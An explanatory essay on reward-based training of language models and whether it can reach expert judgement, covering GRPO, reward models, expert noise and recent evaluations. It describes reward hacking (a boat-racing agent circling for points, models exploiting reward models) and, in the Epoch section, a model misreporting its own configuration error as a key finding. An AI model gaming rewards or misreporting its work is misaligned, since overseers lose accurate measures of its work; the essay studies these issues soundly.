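# Limits of reward functions in training AI for tasks that need expert judgement

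## How reward training works and the argument that it has a limit

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system tries a task, a *reward function* (a rule or program) scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The method is older than language models, and programs that mastered chess and Go used it, as the research firm SemiAnalysis notes in *Scaling reinforcement learning*. Over the past two years it has also become one of the main ways AI companies improve their language models at mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Much valuable work can't be checked this way. Only an experienced person can judge whether a research direction is promising, an investment sound or an essay good, and sometimes even that person has to wait years to find out. Researchers disagree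 about whether training on rewards can make models as good as experts at such work, and much of the disagreement depends on the details of how the training works.

### One step of training

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its parameters, the billions of numbers that training sets, determine the probability of every possible next token, and the model draws one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers call the model a *policy* when they view it as something that chooses what to write or do next. An *attempt*, also called a "rollout", is one complete try at a task. It may be a page of algebra or several hours of editing files and running programs. The *reward* is the attempt's score. The *update* is a small change to the parameters that makes the tokens of good attempts more probable and those of bad attempts less probable.

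That leaves open what counts as good. A score of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one. An older standard method, PPO, trains a second network to predict what score to expect. That network is usually about as large as the policy, and DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gives the expense as a reason to do without it. The Chinese company's alternative is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt with the others. The result of the comparison is the attempt's *advantage*:

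advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a mathematics problem and only the first is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. The right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The update raises the probability of the first attempt and lowers the probability of the other three. To keep the step small, the training method caps how much one step can gain from changing a probability and penalises the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

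Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that in the basic version, every token of an attempt gets the same advantage. If the model took useless steps on the way to the right answer, those steps get +1.73 too. The credit for useless steps averages out only over many attempts.

Implementations differ in whether and how they divide by the standard deviation. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) uses the standard deviation worked out above. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) uses the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger and would give +1.5 and −0.5. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) omits the division. The division matters most when success is rare. If a fraction p of the attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of √((1−p)/p), which is 1.73 at one success in four and 3.87 at one in sixteen, so training strongly reinforces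 a lucky success on a hard problem.

If all four attempts fail, every score equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the update changes nothing. The update also changes nothing if all four succeed. With eight attempts per problem, a model that solves a problem half the time will almost never get eight equal scores, but one that solves it 5% of the time will get them in about two groups out of three. Koyluoglu gave a small untrained model eight tries at each of 37,970 mathematics problems, and it got all eight right or all eight wrong on 51.4% of them. Engineers can discard such groups and draw new ones, as *DAPO* (2025) proposes, or predict which problems will give mixed results, as Koyluoglu does, but neither method helps with a problem the model never solves.

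Reward training strengthens behavior the model already shows some of the time, and only where better outputs score higher than worse ones. If a grader gives the same mark to every investment memo that is at least competent, the model can't learn from those marks what makes a memo excellent.

### Where the reward comes from

Human comparison was the first of the three main sources of reward to shape widely used language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They used a screening test to hire 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked competing outputs on about 33,000 prompts. They trained a second network, the *reward model*, on these rankings to predict which output the contractors would prefer, and used its prediction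 as the reward. Raters preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues note that the preferences used in training came from a specific group, made up mostly of their contractors and researchers.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was unimpressed with this as reinforcement learning. In a passage reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison in August 2024, he called the reward a proxy (a measurable stand-in) for what looks good to people, and added that a model soon learns to game it (Willison, 2024). Five months later DeepSeek released R1, whose training used the second source, a programmatic check. For its experimental sibling R1-Zero, a rule compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, and a compiler ran code against test cases. Answers in the right format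 earned a further reward. No one scored the reasoning that led to the answer. This method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), and by December 2025 Karpathy was describing it as the year's major new stage of training (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The third source is a *rubric*, a written list of weighted criteria. A grader, usually another language model, scores each output against the list. For a reply to a patient, the criteria might include whether the reply checks for other medication and whether it tells someone with chest pain to go to hospital. People write the rubric once, and the grader can use it as often as training requires.

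Developers mix these sources of reward. DeepSeek-AI trained the full R1 model with rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, and with a reward model for general questions. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, produced the 66,000 comparisons used to train the "helpfulness" part of that reward model, judging each pair four times. DeepSeek-AI used the reward model only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead R1 to exploit it.

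The scale has changed since then. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million attempts. In a December 2026 lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) describes current practice as three stages: pre-training on web text, a middle stage on selected text and worked reasoning, and then reinforcement learning across roughly a million environments, meaning tasks with their own tools and scoring. Beam, a model of October 2026, made more than 100 million attempts. By Lambert's figures, R1's reinforcement learning took about 5% as many processor-hours as its pre-training, while Beam's took more than 1.7 times as many. (Much of that time goes on generating attempts, so the share of actual computation is smaller.)

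Reward training has produced large gains in areas where programs can check the work. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and the finished R1 ranked above 96% of human competitors on the programming site Codeforces. Later in 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The investment firm Wing credits these results to this kind of training in *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*. Models have since gone well beyond all of these results.

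### Reward hacking

Training raises the score, whatever the score measures. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) gives the standard illustration. Clark and Amodei, then at OpenAI, were training a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players understand that the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. Clark and Amodei had assumed that a higher score would reflect better racing. The system found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players without having to finish the course.

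This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without doing the task better. The system does not have to intend it. For the boat, circling was the best policy by the measure in use. Better training would not have solved the problem, because a stronger learner would have found the lagoon sooner.

### The argument for a limit

A *checkable task* is one whose result a program can easily and reliably mark right or wrong. A *judgement task* is one whose result can be assessed only by an experienced person or from an outcome that comes much later. Various writers have made parts of the argument that reward training will not reach expert level on judgement tasks. Combined, those parts make the following argument.

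1. No program can check quality in judgement tasks.
2. Real outcomes come too late and too rarely to practise on.
3. Skill from checkable tasks carries over only in part.
4. Stand-ins for the expert's appraisal come apart from it under training.

Hence reward training alone stops short of experts.

Each premise rules out one way for a model to reach expert-level work: checking the work directly, learning from results, transferring skill from elsewhere, and imitating the expert's verdict. The argument needs all four premises, since any one of these methods would be enough if it worked. It allows that models may become competent, and concerns only the gap between competent work and work that experienced professionals would accept as equal to their own.

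Premise 1 has support from DeepSeek-AI itself, which lists among R1's limitations that dependable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing. Karpathy had asked in 2024 how anyone would give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke. One difficulty is that experts rely on tacit knowledge, which they can use but cannot fully put into words or code. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, stated the general point as a "verifier's law": the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. This is a rule of thumb drawn from the history of the field, and nobody has measured the proportion.

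Premise 2 concerns practice. In a November 2025 note that Willison quotes, Karpathy listed three conditions for it: each attempt can start afresh, many attempts are feasible, and an automated process can reward each one. Founding a company meets none of these conditions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, gives further examples: winning court cases, trading and helping a candidate win an election. The outcome may take months or years, and nobody can rerun an election a thousand times with small changes to find out which move changed the result.

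GRPO compares several attempts from the same starting point, but a real company starts only once. With a single attempt, the group's mean score is that attempt's own score, so the advantage is zero. Methods that predict the expected score can use a single attempt, but they must learn to make that prediction, which DeepSeek-AI notes is inherently difficult when the only reward arrives at the end.

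On premise 3, Karpathy said in a 2026 talk that models "fly" on skills that were part of their reinforcement learning and struggle outside them, according to Dubach's summary in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. During the stage of R1's training devoted to reasoning, its AIME accuracy rose from 59.0% to 74.0%. Over the same stage, its score on AlpacaEval, which tests how highly a judge rates general answers, rose only from 50.1 to 55.8, and its score on the similar ArenaHard fell from 77.0 to 73.2. These two scores later rose to 87.6 and 92.3, with most of the gains coming in the stage that added general questions and a preference reward. The results fit the premise only loosely, because answering everyday questions to a judge's liking is quite different from exercising expert judgement. DeepSeek-AI had also built its preference data with ArenaHard's prompt format, which may account for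 part of the final increase.

Premise 4 applies the boat race problem to tasks where the goal is set by an expert's opinion instead of a finishing line. A reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste into one number, which also reflects the annotator's culture and how the question was framed, as Lambert points out in the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*. Training then optimises strongly for that number. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* (2022) proves a strict limit on safe proxies. Two reward functions are unhackable if raising one can never lower the other. Across all possible policies that choose with some randomness, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives training nothing to optimise. For any other proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward, some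 change in policy must therefore raise the proxy and lower the true reward. Whether training will make such a change, and how soon, is an empirical question, and the same paper finds useful unhackable pairs when the set of policies is finite.

### The opposing case

Reward has produced something like expert intuition before. Strong Go players judge positions by a feel they struggle to explain, and programs trained by reinforcement learning surpassed them without anyone writing that feel down. Search helped. According to notes on a lecture by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, Stanford's *RL for LLM Reasoning*, looking ahead during play turns a good predictor of moves into a much stronger player. But the learned part of these programs still supplied much of what people call judgement. This refutes any version of the argument in which reward cannot produce tacit skill at all. It is weaker evidence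 against the four premises, because the rules of Go determine the winner exactly and a program can play millions of games overnight.

The leading companies are betting their money that premise 3 is wrong. Patel doubts this bet but describes it fairly. The idea is that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments will acquire general habits, learning to make progress on an open-ended problem for weeks, recover from mistakes and cope with ambiguity. It may learn slowly in training, but it only has to be trained once for billions of uses. Its speed of learning within a single job is what matters, and Patel grants that this has been improving. A model that learns fast enough on the job would not need to have practised founding companies. Patel's evidence against the bet is thin, resting largely on a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that models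 trained on short texts may do worse on long ones. Patel concedes that this may be reading too much into the remark.

Experts can also supply the reward themselves. In the InstructGPT procedure, senior physicians or fund managers could do the ranking instead of contractors. *Reinforcement learning, agency and taste*, an essay from May 2026, goes further and argues that clean, checkable rewards are not necessary. It argues that people acquire literary taste and scientific judgement from noisy, partial feedback, and that the bottleneck is how much control the learner has over what it explores before the feedback arrives. The comparison with people is fair, but people learn from far fewer attempts than models do. No panel of physicians can read 100 million attempts, so a stand-in has to do most of the scoring, and the result depends on how well its scores keep matching the experts' judgement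 during training.

Reward training may hold up better each year, since most graders are language models, which are themselves improving. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can also collect fresh comparisons on the latest policy and train a new reward model, as many times as they like. Wei observes that preparation can make some tasks easier to check. For example, a programming site's test cases let people check code by running it instead of reading it. Patel expects models to build more of the practice environments themselves, such as accurate copies of office software. However, a more capable policy is also better at finding a grader's weaknesses, and it is unclear whether graders or policies will gain more from the next generation of models.

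Dubach reports that Karpathy thinks everything can be automated eventually and that verifiability mainly determines the order. On that view, the four premises describe the order in which tasks will be automated, with judgement tasks near the end. Someone could accept every premise as a description of today's training and still agree with Karpathy, because the conclusion applies only to reward training used by itself, and companies can add other methods.

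## What expert judgement is and how to tell when a model matches it

The argument for a limit compares models with experts, so testing it requires an account of what expert judgement is and a way to tell when a model matches it. Judgement means assessing a case where the known facts and rules don't settle the answer, but some answers are better than others. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether a tired patient with a slightly abnormal blood test needs a scan. The normal range for the test is knowledge the doctor can look up. Working out a drug dose from the patient's weight is calculation, and everyone who does it correctly gets the same number. The patient's dislike of hospitals is a preference, which can't be wrong in the way a diagnosis can. Deciding whether the patient needs the scan takes judgement. The doctor's answer may be wrong, but no procedure is sure to give the right one, and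 two good doctors may disagree.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described judgement as a form of measurement in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Beyond cognitive biases* (2021). A person gives something a value on a scale, such as a number of years in prison for a crime, using their mind as the measuring instrument. Like any instrument, the mind makes errors, which researchers can study.

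### What experts know but cannot say

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi named tacit knowledge. His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts with cyclists, who keep their balance through many small muscular acts without knowing what those acts are. They rely on the acts while attending to the ride as a whole, and would ride worse if they attended to the acts themselves. Recognising a familiar face works the same way. People can pick it out at a glance, but any description they give of it would fit millions of others. The British police of the time had witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, and even then the picture served as only one clue among others.

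Polanyi extends the point to medicine. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but students learn to apply the lists at the bedside, with a teacher's guidance. The teacher can point to cases but cannot say what they have in common, so the student has to work that out.

Premise 1 rests partly on this gap, but the gap doesn't mean a model can't acquire the skill. The students Polanyi describes learn it from examples and practice, and a neural network can learn from examples too.

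Some tacit knowledge is easier to state than it first appears. Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit could spot infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular incidents and drew out a range of cues. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then built a course for new nurses around the cues.

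The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, argues that "tacit knowledge" covers three things that feel alike to the learner and usually occur together. *Relational* tacit knowledge goes unspoken for ordinary reasons, such as someone keeping a secret or not realising what the other person needs to hear. Collins found much of it among scientists learning to build a new type of laser, who had to spend time with people who already knew how. *Somatic* tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balance on a bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, or is located in society, as Taber (2013) puts it in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of Collins's book. In Collins's example, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may fall short of perfect and still be acceptable. Collins thinks people could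 in principle spell out the relational and somatic kinds, but not the collective kind "as far as we can foresee".

A learner can pick up relational knowledge from examples alone only if it leaves a trace in the work. If a fund manager turns down a company because of something a former employee said over lunch, a thousand of the manager's memos may never reveal the reason, though asking the manager might. Somatic knowledge matters to surgeons but hardly at all to people who write, invest or plan research. Language models have learned a good deal of collective knowledge from text, although it looks like the hardest kind to learn this way. For example, they have learned how formal a letter of condolence should be without anyone writing out the rules. This doesn't refute Collins's claim, which is about what people can make explicit, because a reader can't learn the rules from a model's billions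 of parameters. But the claim gives little reason to think that examples can't teach collective standards, provided the examples are recent, since standards change, and include work that experts rejected.

### When experience produces skill

Experts also have some convictions that they can't explain and that have no basis. Kahneman, who studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied its successes, expected to disagree about intuition but mostly agreed in their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. The paper treats skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back what the expert has stored in memory. This requires an environment with valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn these cues through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback.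 Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

Fire commanders meet both conditions. Klein and two colleagues found that commanders usually thought of only one plan, imagined carrying it out and adjusted it if it had a flaw. The researchers had expected them to compare pairs of options. The commanders' approach works because burning buildings give signs before they collapse and because the commanders had over a decade of experience. It may fail in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the supports is unexpectedly damaged, since hardly any commander has had the chance to learn from such a fire. Chess players meet the conditions even more fully. By one estimate, a master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to learn.

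Stock pickers fail the first condition. If public information predicted how a share would do, buyers would already have acted on it and the price would reflect it, so stock pickers can learn almost nothing from experience. Kahneman and Klein say the same of long-range political forecasting, at which experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Feedback can also mislead. They describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid and felt their tongues to check. The physician did not wash between patients, so the checks spread the disease and made the hunches come true.

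People can be expert at one part of their job and poor at another. In a 1992 review, the psychologist James Shanteau found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts, and a mix of the two among nurses, physicians and auditors. Auditors do well with hard data such as unpaid invoices but may do much worse at noticing fraud. A financial analyst may be good at predicting whether a firm will prosper but unable to tell whether its shares are cheap. "As good as an auditor" is therefore too coarse a target for a model, and a better one would specify the task.

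Confidence does not help to tell these cases apart. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain.

### Formulas that match or beat experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasters, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes ranging from academic success to violence. The formulas used only part of the information the forecasters had, but they were more accurate in almost every case. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies, most of them in psychology and medicine. The formula was better in 63, the two were about equal in 65, and the human was better in 8.

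Most of these tasks had weak and uncertain cues, and the formulas were often wrong too, though less often than the experts, so Kahneman and Klein don't conclude that the experts were incompetent. People with enough practice and feedback normally find a strong, simple cue where one exists. Formulas do better because they pick up weak cues and give them the same weight every time. Even a statistical model of one clinician's own past judgements tends to be more accurate than that clinician. Formulas have requirements too, including a reliable measure of success and a stock of similar past cases, which someone choosing a new line of research doesn't have.

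In medicine, the comparison is less one-sided than the count suggests. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that rules and doctors probably differ because they use different thresholds for calling a case positive. A doctor who sends more patients for scans will miss fewer diseases but raise more false alarms. The better threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which is partly a question of values even though whether a patient has the disease is a question of fact.

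These results mean that matching a professional is a low standard on some tasks. If a formula with a handful of variables can predict who will drop out of college as well as a professional can, a model's equal accuracy is weak evidence that reward training has taught it expert judgement.

### How far experts disagree

Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the word *noise* for unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. In one study, 208 American federal judges set sentences for the same 16 criminal cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random would differ by three and a half years, according to Sibony and Sunstein in *Noise*. Executives at an insurance company expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%, but Kahneman found a difference of 52%. At an investment firm, analysts valued a company from identical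 accounts and were supposed to use the same method, but any two of them differed by 44% on average, according to Sibony in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*.

Noise is separate from bias, which is the average error. The two combine in a standard formula:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here noise is the standard deviation of the errors. If underwriters' quotes are on average $300 too high and vary around that average with a standard deviation of $400, the mean squared error is 90,000 + 160,000 = 250,000, or a typical error of $500. Averaging four independent quotes would halve the noise to $200 but leave the bias at $300. An organisation can measure noise without knowing any right answers, by giving several people the same case, but it needs the right answers to measure bias.

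Some noise comes from one judge being harsher than another overall, and some from a judge being tired or in a bad mood. The largest part is often what Sibony and Sunstein call pattern noise, where two judges rank the same cases in different orders because one is harder on fraud and the other on violence. They trace it to people's individual values and tastes, so it may not all be error.

Experts can disagree widely about the quality of writing. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, had three professional copy-editors read the same 45 news articles and 10 answers to search queries. The editors judged whether each text was "slop", a term for low-quality AI-generated writing, and then highlighted the faulty passages. Their agreement on which texts were slop was no better than chance. The three pairs of editors scored −0.12, 0.11 and 0.01 on Cohen's kappa,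 where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A second measure, less sensitive to how common the label is, gave only 0.07 to 0.21. Yet 64% to 80% of the passages that one editor highlighted overlapped with another's. This figure isn't corrected for chance, so it somewhat overstates their agreement, but it suggests that the editors noticed many of the same faults and disagreed about whether those faults made the whole text slop.

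### Judgements settled by fact, by consensus or not at all

How to score a model depends on what, if anything, would show that a judgement is right. Later facts settle some judgements, such as whether a borrower will default or whether an infant has an infection. Others can only be checked against what experts agree on after careful thought, such as whether a contract is competently drafted or whether Collins's loaf is good enough to sell. Still others are contested, and good experts continue to disagree after they have seen the same evidence and heard each other's reasons. Two editors, for example, may never agree on which of two stories is better.

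Experts can disagree even when a question has a right answer. When two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, at least one of them is wrong, as Sibony points out. Two checks help to separate errors from legitimate differences in judgement. The first is to show the same expert the same case some weeks later, since values are unlikely to explain a changed verdict on unchanged evidence. The second is to have experts give their verdicts independently, then exchange reasons and see whether they converge. If they talk first, the junior ones will drift towards the boss's view. A single piece of work usually involves several kinds of judgement. An investment memo forecasts sales, which can later be checked against the accounts. It also has to be thorough by the profession's standards, and it recommends a level of risk on which sensible investors differ.

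People confused these in the 2026 argument over "taste". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that "taste is a new core skill", but Fitzgerald (2026), in *Why We Like Things*, notes that many of the word's loudest proponents leave it largely undefined. Researchers have defined it, but their definitions differ. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) describes research taste as skill at picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. It tests only the experimental part, on fixed problems where the score is a matter of fact, and measures taste by efficiency, so a researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the computation has twice the taste. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' proposals with the research that people in the same field chose to do, which makes the community the standard. *TIGER* (2026) trains a separate reward model on each researcher's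 own ratings of ideas, which makes taste personal.

A model could do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Measuring how well a model matches the community counts a brilliant idea as a miss if nobody else has had it. *IdeaTaste* partly addresses this problem with blinded expert reviews, in which the AI proposals that matched no human paper fared worst. However, reviewers and authors from the same field may share blind spots.

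### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Disagreement among experts limits the score that even a flawless model can get. Take a yes-or-no question with a right answer, and suppose each expert finds it 85% of the time, with errors independent of everyone else's. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 74.5%

Now use one expert's answers as the key to mark a model that is always right. The model scores 85%, because the key itself is wrong on the other 15%. A key made from the majority vote of three experts is better. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

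0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.614 + 0.325 = 93.9%

| Answer key | Score of a perfect model | Score of a model that is right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 85.0% | 74.5% |
| Majority of three | 93.9% | 80.7% |
| Majority of five | 97.3% | 83.1% |

Raw scores can understate or overstate a model's accuracy. If an expert is right 85% of the time, a model that is right a fraction *a* of the time, with errors independent of the expert's, will score 0.15 + 0.7*a* against that expert's labels. A model that scores 80% is therefore right about 93% of the time, which makes it more accurate than the expert. A model can score above 85% only by repeating some of the expert's mistakes. A perfect copy of the expert would score 100% but be right only 85% of the time. Training that rewards agreement with one expert's labels would favour the copy over a model that is always right.

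These calculations depend heavily on the assumption that experts make errors independently. But experts who learned from the same textbook make some of the same errors, and voting doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. If all three were wrong on exactly the same questions, their majority would be right 85% of the time, no better than any one of them.

### What "human-level" can mean

When the correct answer eventually becomes known, both the model and the experts can be graded against it on the same cases, and the model may turn out to be more accurate than every expert. The comparison needs many cases, since a forecaster with a true accuracy of 85% will typically score between about 81% and 89% on 100 of them. It also needs a simple formula as a baseline, because the experts themselves may have no skill, as may be true of professional stock pickers. Evaluators must also decide which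 human performance to use as the standard. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited at least two experts for each task and used the best attempt, which is harder to match than the average.

Where consensus is the only standard, a reasonable test is to treat the model as one more member of the panel. In the example above, with "right" now meaning what the profession as a whole would conclude, an expert agrees with the majority of three colleagues 80.7% of the time. A model that does the same is as good as one expert by this measure. It can score higher than any single expert by being more consistent, but its score can't show that its judgement is better than the panel's, because it is marked wrong whenever it disagrees with the panel.

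On contested questions there is no accuracy to measure. One workable standard is that a model matches a particular editor's judgement if it predicts the editor's verdicts as well as the editor's own verdicts from last month do. Another is acceptance by peers, which a model achieves when experts who don't know who wrote each piece rate its work as highly as one another's and disagree about it in much the same way. One reader's verdict can't show whether a model meets this second standard. The critic Celine Nguyen, in an essay that Fitzgerald recommends, writes that even Claude Opus 4.8 has not produced a short story Nguyen enjoys more than those of Lydia Davis. Plenty of respected authors would fail the same test with Nguyen. Finding out whether the model's stories are comparable to theirs would take many readers who don't know who wrote each story.

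## How well current models do work that experts grade

In November 2026, the best AI models could often complete software tasks that take a skilled person a week. When experienced people graded models' work by the standards of their own jobs, most of it still fell short, although models were improving quickly by that measure too.

### Time horizons on checkable tasks

The best-known measure of progress on checkable tasks comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and estimates how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the estimate as a logistic curve, which has the form

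chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how steeply success falls with task length, and h is the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be two hours. With a smaller b, the two horizons would be further apart.

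A horizon measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, and the model itself is usually several times faster. A model succeeds about half the time overall on tasks as long as its horizon, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

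METR's earlier measurements used over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with criteria that a program could check. The people it hired had about five years' relevant experience on average, but no prior context for each task. METR therefore compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, who would take longer than someone who already knew the project. By May 2026, these tasks had become too easy for models, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

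*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones in the November update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year.

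The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR estimates how long a task takes using only successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, as expected, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate.

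METR also found in earlier research that models score substantially lower when their work is graded as a whole instead of only on what a program can check.

### METR's judgement tasks

The November update includes work that no program can grade. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers, who design such evaluations professionally, scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

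Accounts differ on how good the evaluation designs were. Faisal writes that no model cleared METR's bar on judgement-heavy work. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". If the bar was basic competence, a design just above it could still be of no use to METR's researchers, who know which evaluations already exist and which ideas have failed. On either account, the best models had not reached the level of METR's staff, but they had improved within a year.

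The philosophy result is harder to interpret because no later fact will settle how good a philosophical argument is, so a model's score depends on whose grades count as correct. The result still suggests that models have trouble both producing work and appraising it.

METR had noticed a related weakness in June, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release. The model solved some software tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed. But on a more open-ended research task, METR (2026) saw it make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. On a checkable task, the model doesn't have to choose a measure of success, because whoever wrote the task has already chosen one.

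Matt Putz, who contributed to the November update, expects that trends on tasks like these will remain hard to establish.

### Everyday work at Epoch AI and OpenAI

The research group Epoch AI tested models on work its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye graded the results against the criteria they would apply to an employee (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of their work if a person had submitted it.

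Some of the mistakes were basic. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output length limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart with too much information, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at picking up a pattern from examples or using judgement.

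A work product usually has to meet all its criteria, so a model that meets 65% of them on average may produce almost no usable work. Suppose a task has ten criteria and a model meets each one independently 65% of the time. It will meet all ten in about 1% of attempts (0.65¹⁰). At 82% per criterion, the figure rises to 14%, and at 95% to 60%. Real criteria aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a model can improve steadily for a long time before people can hand the task over to it.

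Epoch dropped a basic chart-making exercise from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the test hard, but it makes the average score a poor guide to how much of Epoch's work models can do.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models Epoch tested in November met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Models with similar benchmark results can therefore differ widely when experts grade their work. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

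OpenAI has measured how often coding agents (models that write and run code over many steps) finish its researchers' tasks without human help. Its November post, *Research acceleration* (2026), calls the results a "jagged frontier". From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures are OpenAI's own estimates, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Finishing without help is a looser standard than Epoch's, since a researcher may accept a result that still needs work.

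Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. These results don't fit the division between checkable and judgement tasks very well, because a program can test much of that code for speed and correct output, while monitoring a training run seems to require more judgement. The monitoring may have been mostly routine, and the code may have depended on large internal systems that agents find hard to understand.

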